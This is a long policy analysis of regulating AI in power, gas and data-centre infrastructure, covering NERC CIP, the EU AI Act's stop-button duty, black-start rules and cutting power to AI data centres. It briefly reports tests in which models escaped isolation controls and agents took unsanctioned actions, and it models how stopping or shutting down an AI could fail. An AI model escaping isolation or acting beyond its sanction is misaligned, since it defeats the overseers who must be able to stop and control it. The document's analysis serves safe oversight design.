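Tom Alrich, a blogger who often writes about the CIP standards, wants a firm limit on AI in grid operations. He wrote *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* (Energy Central, February 2026) in response to a discussion among grid-security specialists about how to expand the standards to allow AI. He argues that people normally accept a risky technology if they can assess the risk before they use it and can expect the supplier to fix serious faults or at least warn about them.

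In his view, large language models meet neither condition. They are too complex for anyone to audit, and when one misbehaves, the supplier can block that behaviour but cannot be sure it won't return in a slightly different form. Alrich gives the example of an agent that can cut the power to a transmission line in an emergency. No one could be completely certain that the agent would never act on an emergency that didn't exist, and he believes the grid needs that certainty.

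He concludes that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk grid, and that NERC should never rewrite CIP-004 to let agents hold access as if they were people who had passed a background check and completed training.

His demand for certainty is too strict. Protective relays sometimes trip the wrong line, and trained operators make mistakes. Utilities tolerate both because they limit the damage any one error can do.

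The best reply comes from Keirsten Brager, who wrote the Ampyx Cyber articles on change control and argues that a utility's existing staff and controls can govern AI agents, much as change management governs other software. In the voltage example, the company could restrict the agent to switching two capacitor banks, log its every command, and set a conventional relay to disconnect the banks if the voltage rose too high, which would limit the harm whatever the model did.

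This answers Alrich when the agent has a narrow job and the limits don't depend on its cooperation. It is less convincing for an agent with broad access to a control centre's software, because the limits may fail. Ampyx Cyber describes an OpenAI security test in July 2026 in which models got around their isolation controls and ran code on another company's systems. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. These were cybersecurity tests, so they don't show how often a utility's agent would misbehave, but they are a reason not to treat a software boundary as equal to a relay. Brager also acknowledges that some changes to AI never go through the change process that the reply depends on.

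Alrich's argument about CIP-004 is stronger. A background check is useful because a person's past conduct gives some indication of how they will behave, and because they can lose their job or go to prison. An agent whose vendor can replace its model overnight has no stable record and nothing to lose. Utilities do need a way to authorise and revoke an agent's access, but a separate category with narrow permissions would work better than treating the agent as staff.

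Like the equipment suppliers' bright line, Alrich's argument would still not produce an AI-free path, because a smaller model that only manages voltage could stay. He also doesn't object to a language model that advises an authorised person, which he considers outside CIP because the model itself has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes. That is doubtful where operators act on the advice immediately. ERCOT promotes machine-learning recommendations because they help operators decide faster at critical moments. A wrong recommendation at such a moment could do harm well within 15 minutes. NERC's guidance on CIP-002 also includes operators' awareness of grid conditions among the functions a utility should consider.

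### Penalties and who can impose them

In the United States, NERC can enforce the standards under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce them independently. Six regional bodies do most of the routine auditing and enforcement for NERC. The Federal Power Act set the maximum penalty at $1 million a day for each violation, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $1.58 million by 2025. Actual penalties are usually far smaller, and Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Provides Lessons Learned from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits* explains that they vary with the severity of the risk. One of the largest was a $10 million settlement in 2019 that covered 127 violations. In Canada, enforcement depends on the province.

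The transmission company could be fined under the CIP standards for giving its vendor unauthorised access or failing to record a new program. It could not be fined under them for letting a properly documented model control the voltage with no other method available, because no CIP rule forbids this.

Changing that would take a new or revised standard. FERC can order NERC to prepare one on a particular subject but cannot write it itself. The process is slow. In October 2022, a NERC review recommended stronger protection for low-impact systems. NERC submitted the revised standard in December 2024, and FERC approved it in March 2026.

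## What does the EU AI Act require of AI in critical infrastructure, and what does its stop button do?

Unlike the CIP standards, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explicitly regulates AI in infrastructure. The Act classifies some of this AI as "high-risk", and from December 2027 suppliers of high-risk AI will have to give people a way to stop it. However, the Act doesn't ban AI from emergency controls or require a utility to be able to keep its service running after someone stops the AI. The high-risk category might also leave out the AI on which a utility depends most.

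### Two routes into the high-risk category

An AI system can be high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure (such as data centres), road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product.

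The European Commission reads the infrastructure entry narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Under the draft, the entry covers an AI system only if it meets all four conditions in the table.

| Condition | Examples of what falls outside |
|---|---|
| It serves one of the listed sectors | Oil pipelines, hydrogen, and the nuclear parts of a nuclear power plant |
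| Its operator is a "critical entity" that a national government has designated under a separate EU law on resilience | The same AI at a small water company that no government has designated |
| It directly protects the infrastructure against physical risks to people or property | AI that cuts costs, forecasts demand or only informs staff |
| It does more than cybersecurity | A monitor that only looks for intruders on the network |

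The cybersecurity condition would probably exclude the learned security monitor that might block a utility's command to cut power to a data centre, if the monitor's only purpose was cybersecurity.

Chemical plants are not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure, so a machine-learning model that shuts down a pressure vessel in one could become high-risk only through product law. The European Commission gives nearly the same example in its guidance on regulated products, describing AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown.

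### What counts as a safety component

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect in July, changed the definition of a safety component. AI now qualifies if its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended. For instance, the European Commission counts AI that times the closing of lift doors. The supplier may only want an efficient lift, but a fault could injure a passenger.

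The amendments also exclude AI that companies use solely for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or convenience, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

This failure-based test should cover a grid controller that could hurt people by malfunctioning. But in its draft guidelines on infrastructure, the European Commission would count AI as a safety component only if it performs one of six protective functions, such as detecting dangerous conditions or triggering a safe stop. AI that simply runs the equipment does not clearly fit any of the six, however dangerous its failure would be. The draft is about two months older than the amendments, so the final version may resolve this conflict.

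### When a grid cannot run without its AI

Another difficulty is that Recital 55, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the infrastructure entry, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function".

Suppose a transmission company installs AI to keep the voltage from damaging its transformers. At first, the grid could run without the AI because conventional controllers can do the same job, but over the next ten years the company scraps them. Read literally, Recital 55 would then take the AI out of the high-risk category, because the grid could no longer run without it.

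The phrase "safety component" makes sense for older equipment. An emergency button added to protect a machine is a safety component, but a water company's pumps are not, even though the company cannot work without them. AI makes this distinction harder to draw because one model can both run a process and prevent its accidents.

A court would probably not let the phrase exempt the voltage controller. Recitals are not binding by themselves, although courts use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent legal information site. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a recital cannot override an article, and the amended articles contain no exemption for indispensable AI. But Annex III covers only AI "intended" as a safety component, so a supplier that sold its controller as an efficiency product could still argue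 that the annex does not cover it. The better reading is that an indispensable controller is high-risk if its failure would endanger people, but a utility cannot be sure of this until a court rules.

The examples in the European Commission's draft do not settle the matter.

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises heavy loads on weak bridges | Yes | It helps prevent a collapse, and staff can manage the bridge without it |
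| Analyses traffic flow without changing the signals | No | It only provides insights, and traffic systems can function without it |
| Measures pressure in a water network | Yes | Recital 55 names such systems |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | The existing safety systems work independently |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
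| Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |

In its draft, the Commission counts the ability to manage without the AI in favor of a high-risk rating for the bridge system but against one for the traffic system. The two grid systems are also hard to tell apart, since a warning of a coming outage supports a decision about grid stability. The Commission also writes that human involvement has no effect on whether a use is high-risk, yet it excludes the outage warning partly because of the operator's role.

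The draft also gives little weight to the loss of a service. It excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to physical harm is not direct, though it accepts that a bad forecast could disrupt the electricity supply. AI that helps restart a grid after a blackout would probably be excluded for a similar reason, since its job is to restore service. The Act's strictest duties might therefore not apply to it.

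### How a backup affects the rating

Under the draft, a company deciding whether its AI is a safety component should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. CIP-002, by contrast, requires utilities to ignore backups when they rate equipment. If a European gas company kept a conventional pressure-relief system, its AI might no longer count as high-risk.

This could encourage companies to keep protection that works without AI. But the draft sets no standard for the backup, which could be untested or contain AI itself. Once the AI leaves the category, the Act also no longer requires its supplier to provide a stop button. A company could get the lower rating with a good backup and then let it deteriorate.

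The European Commission acknowledges in the draft's general part that the draft is not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives companies the same examples as the draft and still refers them to it.

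### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the Act sets out how people must be able to oversee high-risk AI. The table shows how it applies to AI that controls pressure in a gas network.

| Clause | What the AI's design must allow | In the gas company's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effective oversight by people while the AI is in use | A screen shows what the AI is doing to each valve |
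| 2 | Oversight that prevents or reduces risks, including from foreseeable misuse | The supplier plans for an operator who leaves the AI running during pipe repairs |
| 3 | Measures that suit the risk and the AI's autonomy, which the supplier builds in or specifies for the user | The supplier builds the stop function and specifies the training operators need |
| 4(a) | Understanding the AI's limits and noticing when it malfunctions | The operator knows that its training data included no burst pipes |
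| 4(b) | Awareness of the tendency to rely on AI too much | Training covers cases in which the AI was wrong |
| 4(c) | Correct interpretation of its output | The operator can tell a measured pressure from a predicted one |
| 4(d) | Deciding not to use the AI, or overriding or reversing its output | The operator sets a valve by hand |
| 4(e) | Intervening in its operation, or interrupting it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | The operator stops the AI without endangering the town's gas supply |

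A fifth clause applies only to biometric identification.

The stop requirement is somewhat flexible, since it allows a "similar procedure" instead of a button and everything in clause 4 applies "as appropriate and proportionate". A supplier could cite those words to justify a slower or less direct stop for a minor system, but would struggle to justify one for a system that controls gas pressure.

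The provider has to design the stop function. For infrastructure AI, it also checks its own compliance, without an outside body. The deployer, the organisation using the AI, has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At the gas company, these would normally be the control-room operators. If the company built the AI itself, it would have both sets of duties. The European Commission warns that a company can also take on the provider's duties by substantially changing a high-risk product or by putting other AI to a high-risk use.

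### What Article 14 leaves open

Article 14 does not forbid AI in the path between the stop button and the system it stops. The button could be an icon on the operator's screen, and its signal could pass through a learned model that checks commands for signs of an attack. If that model could block the command, the supplier would struggle to show that a person can stop the AI. If the model only relayed the command, the design might comply, even though the button would fail whenever the model was offline.

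The model in the stop path could also be high-risk, because the draft's six functions include supervising another system that performs a safety function. It would then need its own stop. Only a control without AI would end this chain, but the Act doesn't require one.

The Act is also vague about what happens after the AI is stopped. It requires high-risk AI to be resilient to errors and faults, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one optional way to achieve this. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time that the service must keep running without the AI, or require regular drills with the AI off. The EU's resilience law requires critical entities such as gas, water and electricity companies to plan how they will resume essential services after an incident. But it exempts digital infrastructure, including data centres, from that duty, and it doesn't specifically address the loss of AI.

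### Pressing stop on an AI that controls gas pressure

Suppose a station receives gas at 40 bar from the national network and reduces the pressure to 4 bar for a town. An AI system adjusts the station's valve through the day to follow demand. The numbers are invented and simplified.

The town's pipes have a volume of 1,000 cubic metres, so each extra 1,000 cubic metres of gas, measured at atmospheric pressure, raises the pressure by about 1 bar:

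change in pressure per hour = (gas entering − gas used) ÷ 1,000

At seven on a winter morning, the town uses 10,000 cubic metres an hour, and the AI has opened the valve just enough to supply that. The operator sees the AI giving odd commands and presses the stop button. The AI halts in all three designs below, but the town is safe in only one.

| What the stop does | Effect on pressure | Outcome |
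|---|---|---|
| Freezes the valve where it is | When demand drops to 8,000 cubic metres an hour, pressure rises by 2 bar an hour | After 30 minutes the pressure reaches 5 bar, and a separate safety valve cuts off the gas |
| Closes the valve | Pressure falls by 10 bar an hour | The town runs out of gas in 24 minutes |
| Hands the valve to a conventional regulator | Pressure stays near 4 bar | Supply continues |

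Freezing the valve is dangerous because a setting that is right at seven o'clock is wrong an hour later. The town loses its gas even if the safety valve works, and pipes may leak or burst if it fails.

Closing the valve can also be dangerous, because it puts out the flames in people's boilers and cookers. When the gas returns, it could escape unburnt from older appliances that don't shut themselves off, so crews may have to visit every building before they can restore the supply. In a large town, a stop button that merely halts the system could therefore cause an emergency by leaving people without heating for days.

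A good stop would do four things:

1. **Block the AI's commands at the valve's own controller.** If the stop only sends the AI a request to finish, a malfunctioning AI might go on moving the valve.
2. **Start the regulator from the valve's current position.** The pressure then doesn't jump during the handover.
3. **Leave the overpressure protection alone.** The safety valve should keep its own sensor and work whether the AI is on or off.
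4. **Keep the AI out until a person readmits it.** Otherwise, an automatic restart could undo the operator's decision.

If the pressure regulator works with a spring and a diaphragm, it needs no electricity and cannot run a model, so the company would have a way to hold the pressure without AI. Article 14 would apparently also allow a second AI controller to take over, which would be useless if the order was to switch off all AI.

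The safe state also depends on the emergency. If an excavator has torn open a gas main, the operator may need to close the valve at once. The control room therefore needs one control to stop the AI and another to stop the gas, and Article 14 covers only the first.

The gas company might not have even that duty. If its supplier sells the AI as a way to reduce leaks, and the conventional regulator and safety valve remain in place, the draft guidelines give the supplier good grounds to argue that the AI isn't high-risk. If the company had removed the regulator, so that the station couldn't run without the AI, the supplier could cite Recital 55 to make the same argument. On these readings, unless product law applied, the Act's high-risk rules could exclude both the station best protected against losing its AI and the one that depends on it completely.

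### How machinery law treats an emergency stop

The EU's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is more specific about what a stop has to achieve. It replaces an older directive in January 2027 and generally requires machines to have an emergency stop unless one would not reduce the risk. The European Commission describes the emergency stop as a red button on a yellow background, plus everything needed to stop the machine's hazardous functions quickly "without creating any further risks". The duty therefore covers the dangerous movement as well as the software that commands it.

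The regulation also requires the emergency stop to work at all times, in every operating mode. If necessary, the stop must trigger a protective movement, such as opening a pair of rollers to free someone's hand. The stop command must stay in force until a person deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Manufacturers may use the emergency stop only as a backup to other protection.

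Article 14 has no equivalent of the rule on restarting. Such a rule would have been easy to add and would settle whether an AI system may switch itself back on after a person has stopped it.

The machinery rules do not exclude AI from the stop path either. But they require an outside assessment when a manufacturer uses certain self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, whereas suppliers of infrastructure AI assess their own systems. Copying the machinery rules word for word would not solve the problem at the pressure station, because stopping a gas network does not make it safe the way stopping a machine can.

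Under the Omnibus, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. These must match the AI Act's detailed duties, which will not apply directly to machinery. They could combine Article 14's oversight duties with the stricter rules on emergency stops.

### Fines

A provider or deployer that breaches its high-risk duties could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a supplier with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit would be €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a supplier with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. The Omnibus extended this lower limit to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms.

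National authorities will enforce the rules on infrastructure AI, even when a supplier builds its product on its own general-purpose model, a case the EU's AI Office would usually handle. Each country also decides whether and how much to fine public bodies, so a municipal water company might pay nothing for a breach that would bring a private one a large fine.

### The case for and against the delay

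The Omnibus delayed the start of the duties for infrastructure AI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

In the preamble to the amendments, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervision, which made compliance more of a burden than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Without the delay, suppliers would have had to guess what an inspector would accept as a "safe state", and a hasty design could have been as dangerous as the frozen gas valve.

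Even with the delay, the standards may not be ready in time. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the EU dropped a plan to link the start date to the standards, so the new dates apply whether or not the standards exist.

The exemption for AI already in use is a more lasting problem. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the Act will not cover infrastructure AI in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. Routine retraining might not count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but a private gas company that installs its AI in November 2027 could run it for decades without a stop function that meets Article 14. The postponement gave companies another 16 months to install exempt systems.

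The case for delay is reasonable for duties that depend on detailed standards, such as those on data quality. It is much weaker for the stop function, because engineers have built safe stops for decades and machinery law already shows how to specify them. The EU could have postponed the other duties while requiring every new infrastructure system to have a stop from August 2026.

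## Do the rules for restarting a dead grid show how to require recovery without AI?

The rules for restarting a dead grid are the best existing model for requiring recovery without AI, because they cover how to restore a service after it has stopped, which the EU AI Act mostly leaves out. They require grid companies to choose the equipment in advance, test it and rehearse using it. But they are written for power failures in which the software can still be trusted, so a company could pass every test with AI running throughout.

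### How a black start works

Large power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls, so most cannot start on a dead grid. Restarting the grid, called a black start, begins with one that can. *Black start capability*, a glossary entry based on EU law, defines this as the ability to recover from a total shutdown using a dedicated auxiliary power source, without any outside electricity supply.

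1. **One unit starts itself.** At a hydroelectric station, a diesel generator or battery powers the controls and opens the water gates. Staff at the plant often run this step from a local panel.
2. **The unit energises a cranking path.** This is the chain of lines and substations leading to a larger plant. Control-room operators first open the breakers around it, so that the small unit doesn't try to feed a whole city. They then close the breakers along the path one at a time, by remote control if it works and otherwise by telephoning a crew.
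3. **The larger plant starts, and an island grows.** An island is a part of the grid that runs by itself. Operators agree by telephone with the local distribution company on how many customers to reconnect, and add them in blocks.
4. **The islands join.** Operators adjust two islands until their voltage, frequency and timing match, then close the breaker between them. A conventional relay usually blocks the breaker if the match is poor.

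The third step is delicate because each new block slows the generators. Suppose an island has one 100-megawatt unit, and its speed governor lets the frequency fall by 2 hertz between no load and full load. Reconnecting a 10-megawatt block then lowers the frequency by

(10 ÷ 100) × 2 = 0.2 hertz

once the governor has settled, after a brief and deeper dip. A 40-megawatt block would lower it by 0.8 hertz, and the dip might trip the unit and black out the island again. Operators therefore add a small block, bring the frequency back to normal and call for the next one. They also have to allow for homes drawing more power than usual at first, because every heater and refrigerator starts at once.

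A person can do this arithmetic on paper. Software can help choose the blocks and the route, and NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, has been developing a decision-support tool for restoration. If a plan works only with such a tool running, the restart also depends on the tool, whether or not it contains machine learning.

### What the rules require

Three sets of rules cover most of North America, the European Union and Great Britain.

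| | North America | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Each transmission operator identifies its black-start units and cranking paths; a regional coordinator has a wider plan | Each transmission operator designs a plan and identifies the plants and substations it needs | As in the EU, plus a yearly report on readiness |
| Testing | Each unit every three years; the plan every five, by test, simulation or study of real events | Each unit every three years; the plan every five, by simulation | As in the EU |
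| Training | Yearly for control-room operators; two hours every two years for crews with unusual restoration tasks; two regional drills a year | Under a separate EU guideline on grid operation | Awareness training for the plants involved, and training across the industry |
| Backup power and voice links | No number of hours in the restoration standards; other standards require a second voice link and a backup control centre | 24 hours for voice links, control rooms and essential substations | 72 hours for critical tools and voice links |
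| Time target | None | None | 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours; all demand within five days |

The North American duties come from two NERC standards. *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* covers the companies that run the transmission grid, and *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* covers the regional coordinators above them. Unlike the CIP security standards, both apply to equipment based on whether it is needed for recovery. A black-start generator that CIP rates as low impact still needs a live test every three years.

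The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), a network code on emergencies and restoration, requires voice equipment to carry the calls the plan needs for at least 24 hours without outside electricity, even if any single piece of that equipment fails. Companies must test these links every year. The chapter on *Compliance and Review*, in the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, specifies what the five-yearly simulation must include, such as the route from the self-starting plants and the reconnection of customers.

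Only Great Britain sets a deadline for getting the power back. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* gives 31 December 2026 as the date by which everything needed to meet the target must be in place, and Ofgem (2024), the energy regulator's decision on the technical rules behind the standard, repeats that date. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2026–27* commits the operator to meeting it, with the industry's cooperation. According to NESO, Britain has never had a total shutdown, so that commitment rests on contracts, component tests and simulations.

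A time target is useful because it measures the result. Under the North American and EU rules, a company could own good equipment, test it on schedule and still take a week to restore supply. A time target also makes gaps between rules easier to see. Five days is 120 hours, so a British control room or telephone exchange with 72 hours of backup power needs grid power or a fuel delivery well before the last customers are reconnected.

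### The Iberian blackout as a test

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The following times come from ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, and a Spanish government committee's report, La Moncloa's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | France re-energises a line into the Basque Country |
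| 13:04 | Morocco begins to supply the south of Spain; the supply later drops out, and operators have to restart the southern island |
| 15:14 | The first Spanish thermal power unit connects |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed after earlier failures |
| 18:36 | Spain sends power to Portugal over a first line |
| 19:53 | The Catalan and Basque islands join |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
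| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

This was fast for a blackout of that size, but much of the recovery relied on neighbouring grids. Spain's three main electrical islands were connected to France or Morocco, and Spain had French power within 11 minutes. Portugal had no live neighbour, so it had to wait more than three and a half hours for power from the first of its own plants. *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, identifies the plants as Castelo de Bode and Tapada do Outeiro.

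Some of the black-start plants named in Spain's restoration plan failed when needed. According to La Moncloa, several plants with a legal duty to start by themselves could not do so stably, and joined only when electricity reached them from a part of the grid that was already running. This slowed the rebuilding of the core transmission network. The plants' failure is a good reason to doubt any backup that exists mainly as a written plan or legal duty.

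The committee also found that several distribution companies could not operate some of their substations remotely, even after those substations had power again, and had to send crews. Telephone and data links between control centres and crews were unreliable, and in at least one case the links between the national operator and distributors were too. A breaker fault delayed one of the lines to Portugal by about five hours. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack, so these problems occurred while operators still had software they could trust.

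Spain's grid operators restored about half of demand before restarting, at 00:06, the central automatic system that continually adjusts power plants across the mainland to balance supply and demand. Until then, they relied on instructions to plants, the generators' own governors and the steadying effect of the connection to France. The early stages of a restart therefore do not require this kind of central automation, which is encouraging for anyone planning to do without AI. But the operators still had their screens, digital relays and much of their remote control, so this is only weak evidence about restarting a grid without software.

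The official recommendations concentrate on the parts that failed. As presented to the press, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) groups its advice on restoration under black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the panel wants mandatory black-start tests every three years and after significant changes to a plant's voltage regulators or protection. The requirement to retest after changes would transfer well to AI, because retraining a model can change a plant's behaviour long before the next scheduled test. Dos Santos Cardoso and Palma (2026) report that a parliamentary group in Portugal recommended 72 hours of independent power for key services and an overhaul of the emergency services' radio network.

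Other recommendations from the same investigations would increase automation. Spanish operators manually switched the devices that hold down grid voltage, and they had connected only about 58% of that capacity when the voltage surged. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports the panel's conclusion that automation must replace such manual interventions. A relay with a fixed voltage limit could do this, so the recommendation doesn't require machine learning. But the Spanish committee also cites the EU's cybersecurity directive on adopting AI, where appropriate, to strengthen network security. A utility that followed this advice might install the kind of learned monitor that could block emergency commands.

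### Who has to be able to run an island?

Islanding can also protect a region from a blackout. A region that separates from a failing grid in time, and can balance its own supply and demand, does not need a black start. The same ability would help if a neighbouring grid lost control of its software.

Early on 24 February 2022, Ukraine and Moldova disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grids for a planned test of about three days, as a step towards joining the continental European grid. Russia invaded a few hours later. The two countries did not reconnect to the east, and ran their joint grid in isolation for nearly three weeks, until European operators linked it to the continental grid on 16 March. Preparing for a short test had given them a capability they then needed for much longer. But Ukraine had large nuclear, hydroelectric and thermal plants, and its grid was live when it separated,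 so a single city or industrial site could not count on doing the same.

Few rules outright require that part of a grid be able to separate on purpose and keep running as an island. NERC makes planners identify islands that might form in a disturbance and design automatic load shedding for them, but no NERC standard requires a utility to be able to create one deliberately and keep it running. EU connection rules require larger generators to be able to take part in an island if the grid operator asks for it, but leave black-start capability optional unless a country makes it compulsory, as Spain has for certain plants. To protect repair crews, the common North American standard for small generators, such as rooftop solar, requires them to stop feeding an unplanned island within two seconds. It permits planned islands but doesn't require them.

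Starting a generator does not ensure that an island, a section of grid running on its own, will stay stable. In advice on Australia's restart standard, AEMO (2025), the national market operator, asked for flexibility to buy services that keep an island stable, including voltage and frequency control and customers with steady demand. Australia had tended to treat restart services mainly as starting generators. A rule on recovery without AI could make the same mistake if it covered switches and diesel engines but not whatever keeps the frequency steady for the next three days.

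Islands could also lower the cost of such a rule. A country could first require each region to have one island that can start and run without AI and supply hospitals, water pumps and telephone exchanges, then decide whether to extend the requirement to the rest of the grid.

### When the battery runs out first

A restoration plan has to bring power back to each substation before its battery runs out. In the following example, all the figures are invented. A substation has a 200 ampere-hour battery, and its equipment draws a steady 20 amperes:

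200 ÷ 20 = 10 hours.

The plan restores power to the substation after nine hours, an hour before a battery at its original capacity would run out. If the battery has aged to 80% of that capacity, it lasts only eight hours, and the control room loses contact with the substation an hour before power returns.

Now suppose the control room has to restore the grid without the AI tools it normally uses, and takes 50% longer. Power arrives after 13.5 hours. Even a new battery is flat by then. One of the devices at the substation is a computer running a fault-detection model, which draws 5 of the 20 amperes. If staff disconnect it at the start, the battery lasts

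200 ÷ 15 = 13.3 hours,

which is still about ten minutes short. The substation could fail the AI-free plan although it has no AI in its breaker controls and its battery meets the ordinary plan.

The EU's 24-hour rule would solve this problem for an essential substation, at the cost of a battery of 24 × 20 = 480 ampere-hours, or 600 to allow for ageing. The rule applies only to substations that the plan identifies as essential, however. If 40 ordinary substations go flat, and the company has five crews who each need 90 minutes per site including travel, a full round takes

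(40 ÷ 5) × 1.5 = 12 hours.

Crews in Ukraine restored power by hand in about half that time in 2015, but the surrounding grid had power. A rule that only required a lever on each breaker would not address the shortage of crews.

### A template for recovery without AI

The restart rules could be adapted for AI without much invention, since most of the additions are conditions on duties that already exist.

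| Existing duty | What an AI-free version would add |
|---|---|
| Identify the plants, lines and substations in the plan | List every learned component along those paths, and what stops working without it |
| Give voice links and essential substations their own power | Show that calls still connect if the telephone carrier's AI is off too |
| Test each black-start unit live every three years | Disconnect the AI and the vendor's remote access during the test, and repeat it after major changes to models or controls |
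| Train operators and hold drills | Switch off AI recommendations and the AI's sorting of alarms during the drill |
| Meet a time target, as in Great Britain | Meet a target with the AI off, which may be a longer one |
| Keep a copy of the plan in the control rooms | Keep one on paper, with a clean offline copy of the conventional software and its settings |

The last row addresses a small gap in the current rules. NERC requires the plan to be available in both the primary and the backup control room, but accepts an electronic copy. An electronic copy is convenient in a power failure, since control rooms have generators, but it is less safe if the company has had to shut down its document system because it no longer trusts the network.

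The live tests matter most. A black-start test commonly isolates a generator and makes it energise a dead conductor, which is hard to fake. But if a learned model adjusts the turbine's governor during the test, the company doesn't learn whether the unit can start without it. Rewriting the test procedure to exclude such models would cost little, but fixing the plants that then failed would be expensive.

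### Power failures and failures of trust

A blackout is obvious, and the EU's operating rules define it precisely. A grid is in the blackout state if it has lost more than half its demand or has had no voltage anywhere for at least three minutes, and this triggers the restoration plan. A grid is in an emergency state if essential control tools are unavailable for more than 30 minutes. The rules have no comparable trigger for tools that are running normally but might be giving false information. A rule requiring recovery without AI would have to specify who can judge the tools unreliable and on what evidence, because the damage could happen before there is proof.

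The grid would probably also still be live. Blacking out a country to remove its AI would be absurd in almost any circumstances, so operators would have to switch from AI to conventional control while millions of people were using electricity. A black-start plan begins from a dead and fairly simple grid, and contains no steps for this handover. Operators would need such steps for each function, just as a gas company needs its conventional regulator to start from the valve's current position.

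A backup control centre doesn't protect against faults it shares with the primary. NERC submitted its restoration standards for approval together with a standard on losing a control centre, which requires a backup that doesn't depend on the primary. That backup would still work after a fire in the primary's building. But if both centres run the same model or install the same faulty update, moving staff to the backup wouldn't solve the problem. Nuclear regulators worried about this kind of common-cause failure and demanded diversity, but the restoration rules have no equivalent requirement.

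Help from neighbours could fail for a similar reason. France could help Spain restore power in 2025 because the blackout stopped near their border. An international order to switch off a widely used model, or a fault in the model, would affect both countries at once. Planners should therefore assume less outside help than Spain received, and look more closely at Portugal's efforts to restart its grid that afternoon.

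In one respect, recovery without AI is easier to rehearse than recovery from a blackout. No operator can cut power to a whole country to test its restart plan, so the rules rely on testing single plants and simulating the rest. But a grid company can switch off its own AI on a quiet Sunday night, with the conventional controls ready, and switch it back on if the voltage starts to drift. It could repeat the exercise in winter, during a storm or with half the usual staff, and gradually lengthen it from an hour to several days.

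## Can a grid operator cut the power to an AI data centre, and would that stop it?

A grid company can usually cut the grid supply to a data centre within minutes, but the computers inside will usually keep running on generators that companies install for power cuts. On 22 July 2026, after a routine fault on the grid, data centres in Northern Virginia drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts unexpectedly switched to their own generators, according to PJM (2026), which runs the power grid across much of the eastern United States. Utility Dive reports that this happened in two waves and that demand across PJM's whole system fell by 3.8%. PJM does not report how many servers stayed on.

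To stop the AI by cutting power, someone would therefore have to open the utility's breakers and also stop the site from supplying itself.

### Who owns the breakers

Electricity reaches a large data centre over one or more high-voltage lines. It then passes through substation breakers, a main transformer that lowers the voltage, the site's switchgear and a bank of batteries before reaching the servers. Normally, the transmission company owns the lines and their breakers, and the data-centre company owns everything from the switchgear inwards.

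*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) reports that NERC's draft standards for data centres allow for the main transformer to belong to the data centre, the transmission company, the local distributor or a power-plant company. An emergency plan has to name the owner of each breaker, because a utility's control room may not be able to operate a customer's breaker remotely.

Cutting power to a data centre with two feeds requires opening a breaker on each. If the data centre takes power directly from a neighbouring power plant, opening the utility's breakers may leave that connection intact, and the two could keep running together while disconnected from the grid.

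### One site after disconnection

Take a data centre that draws 100 megawatts through two feeds. It has batteries for five minutes at full load, diesel generators and 1.2 million litres of fuel. The generators burn 0.25 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 25,000 litres an hour at full load, so the tanks last

1,200,000 ÷ 25,000 = 48 hours.

All these figures are invented, and real sites differ widely.

| Time after both breakers open | At the site | Does the AI still run? |
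|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The batteries take over without a gap | Yes |
| 15 seconds | The generators start automatically | Yes |
| 1 minute | The generators carry the whole site | Yes |
| 5 minutes | The batteries would be empty if no generator had started | Yes, unless the generators failed |
| 48 hours | The tanks run dry at full load | Only if more fuel has arrived |
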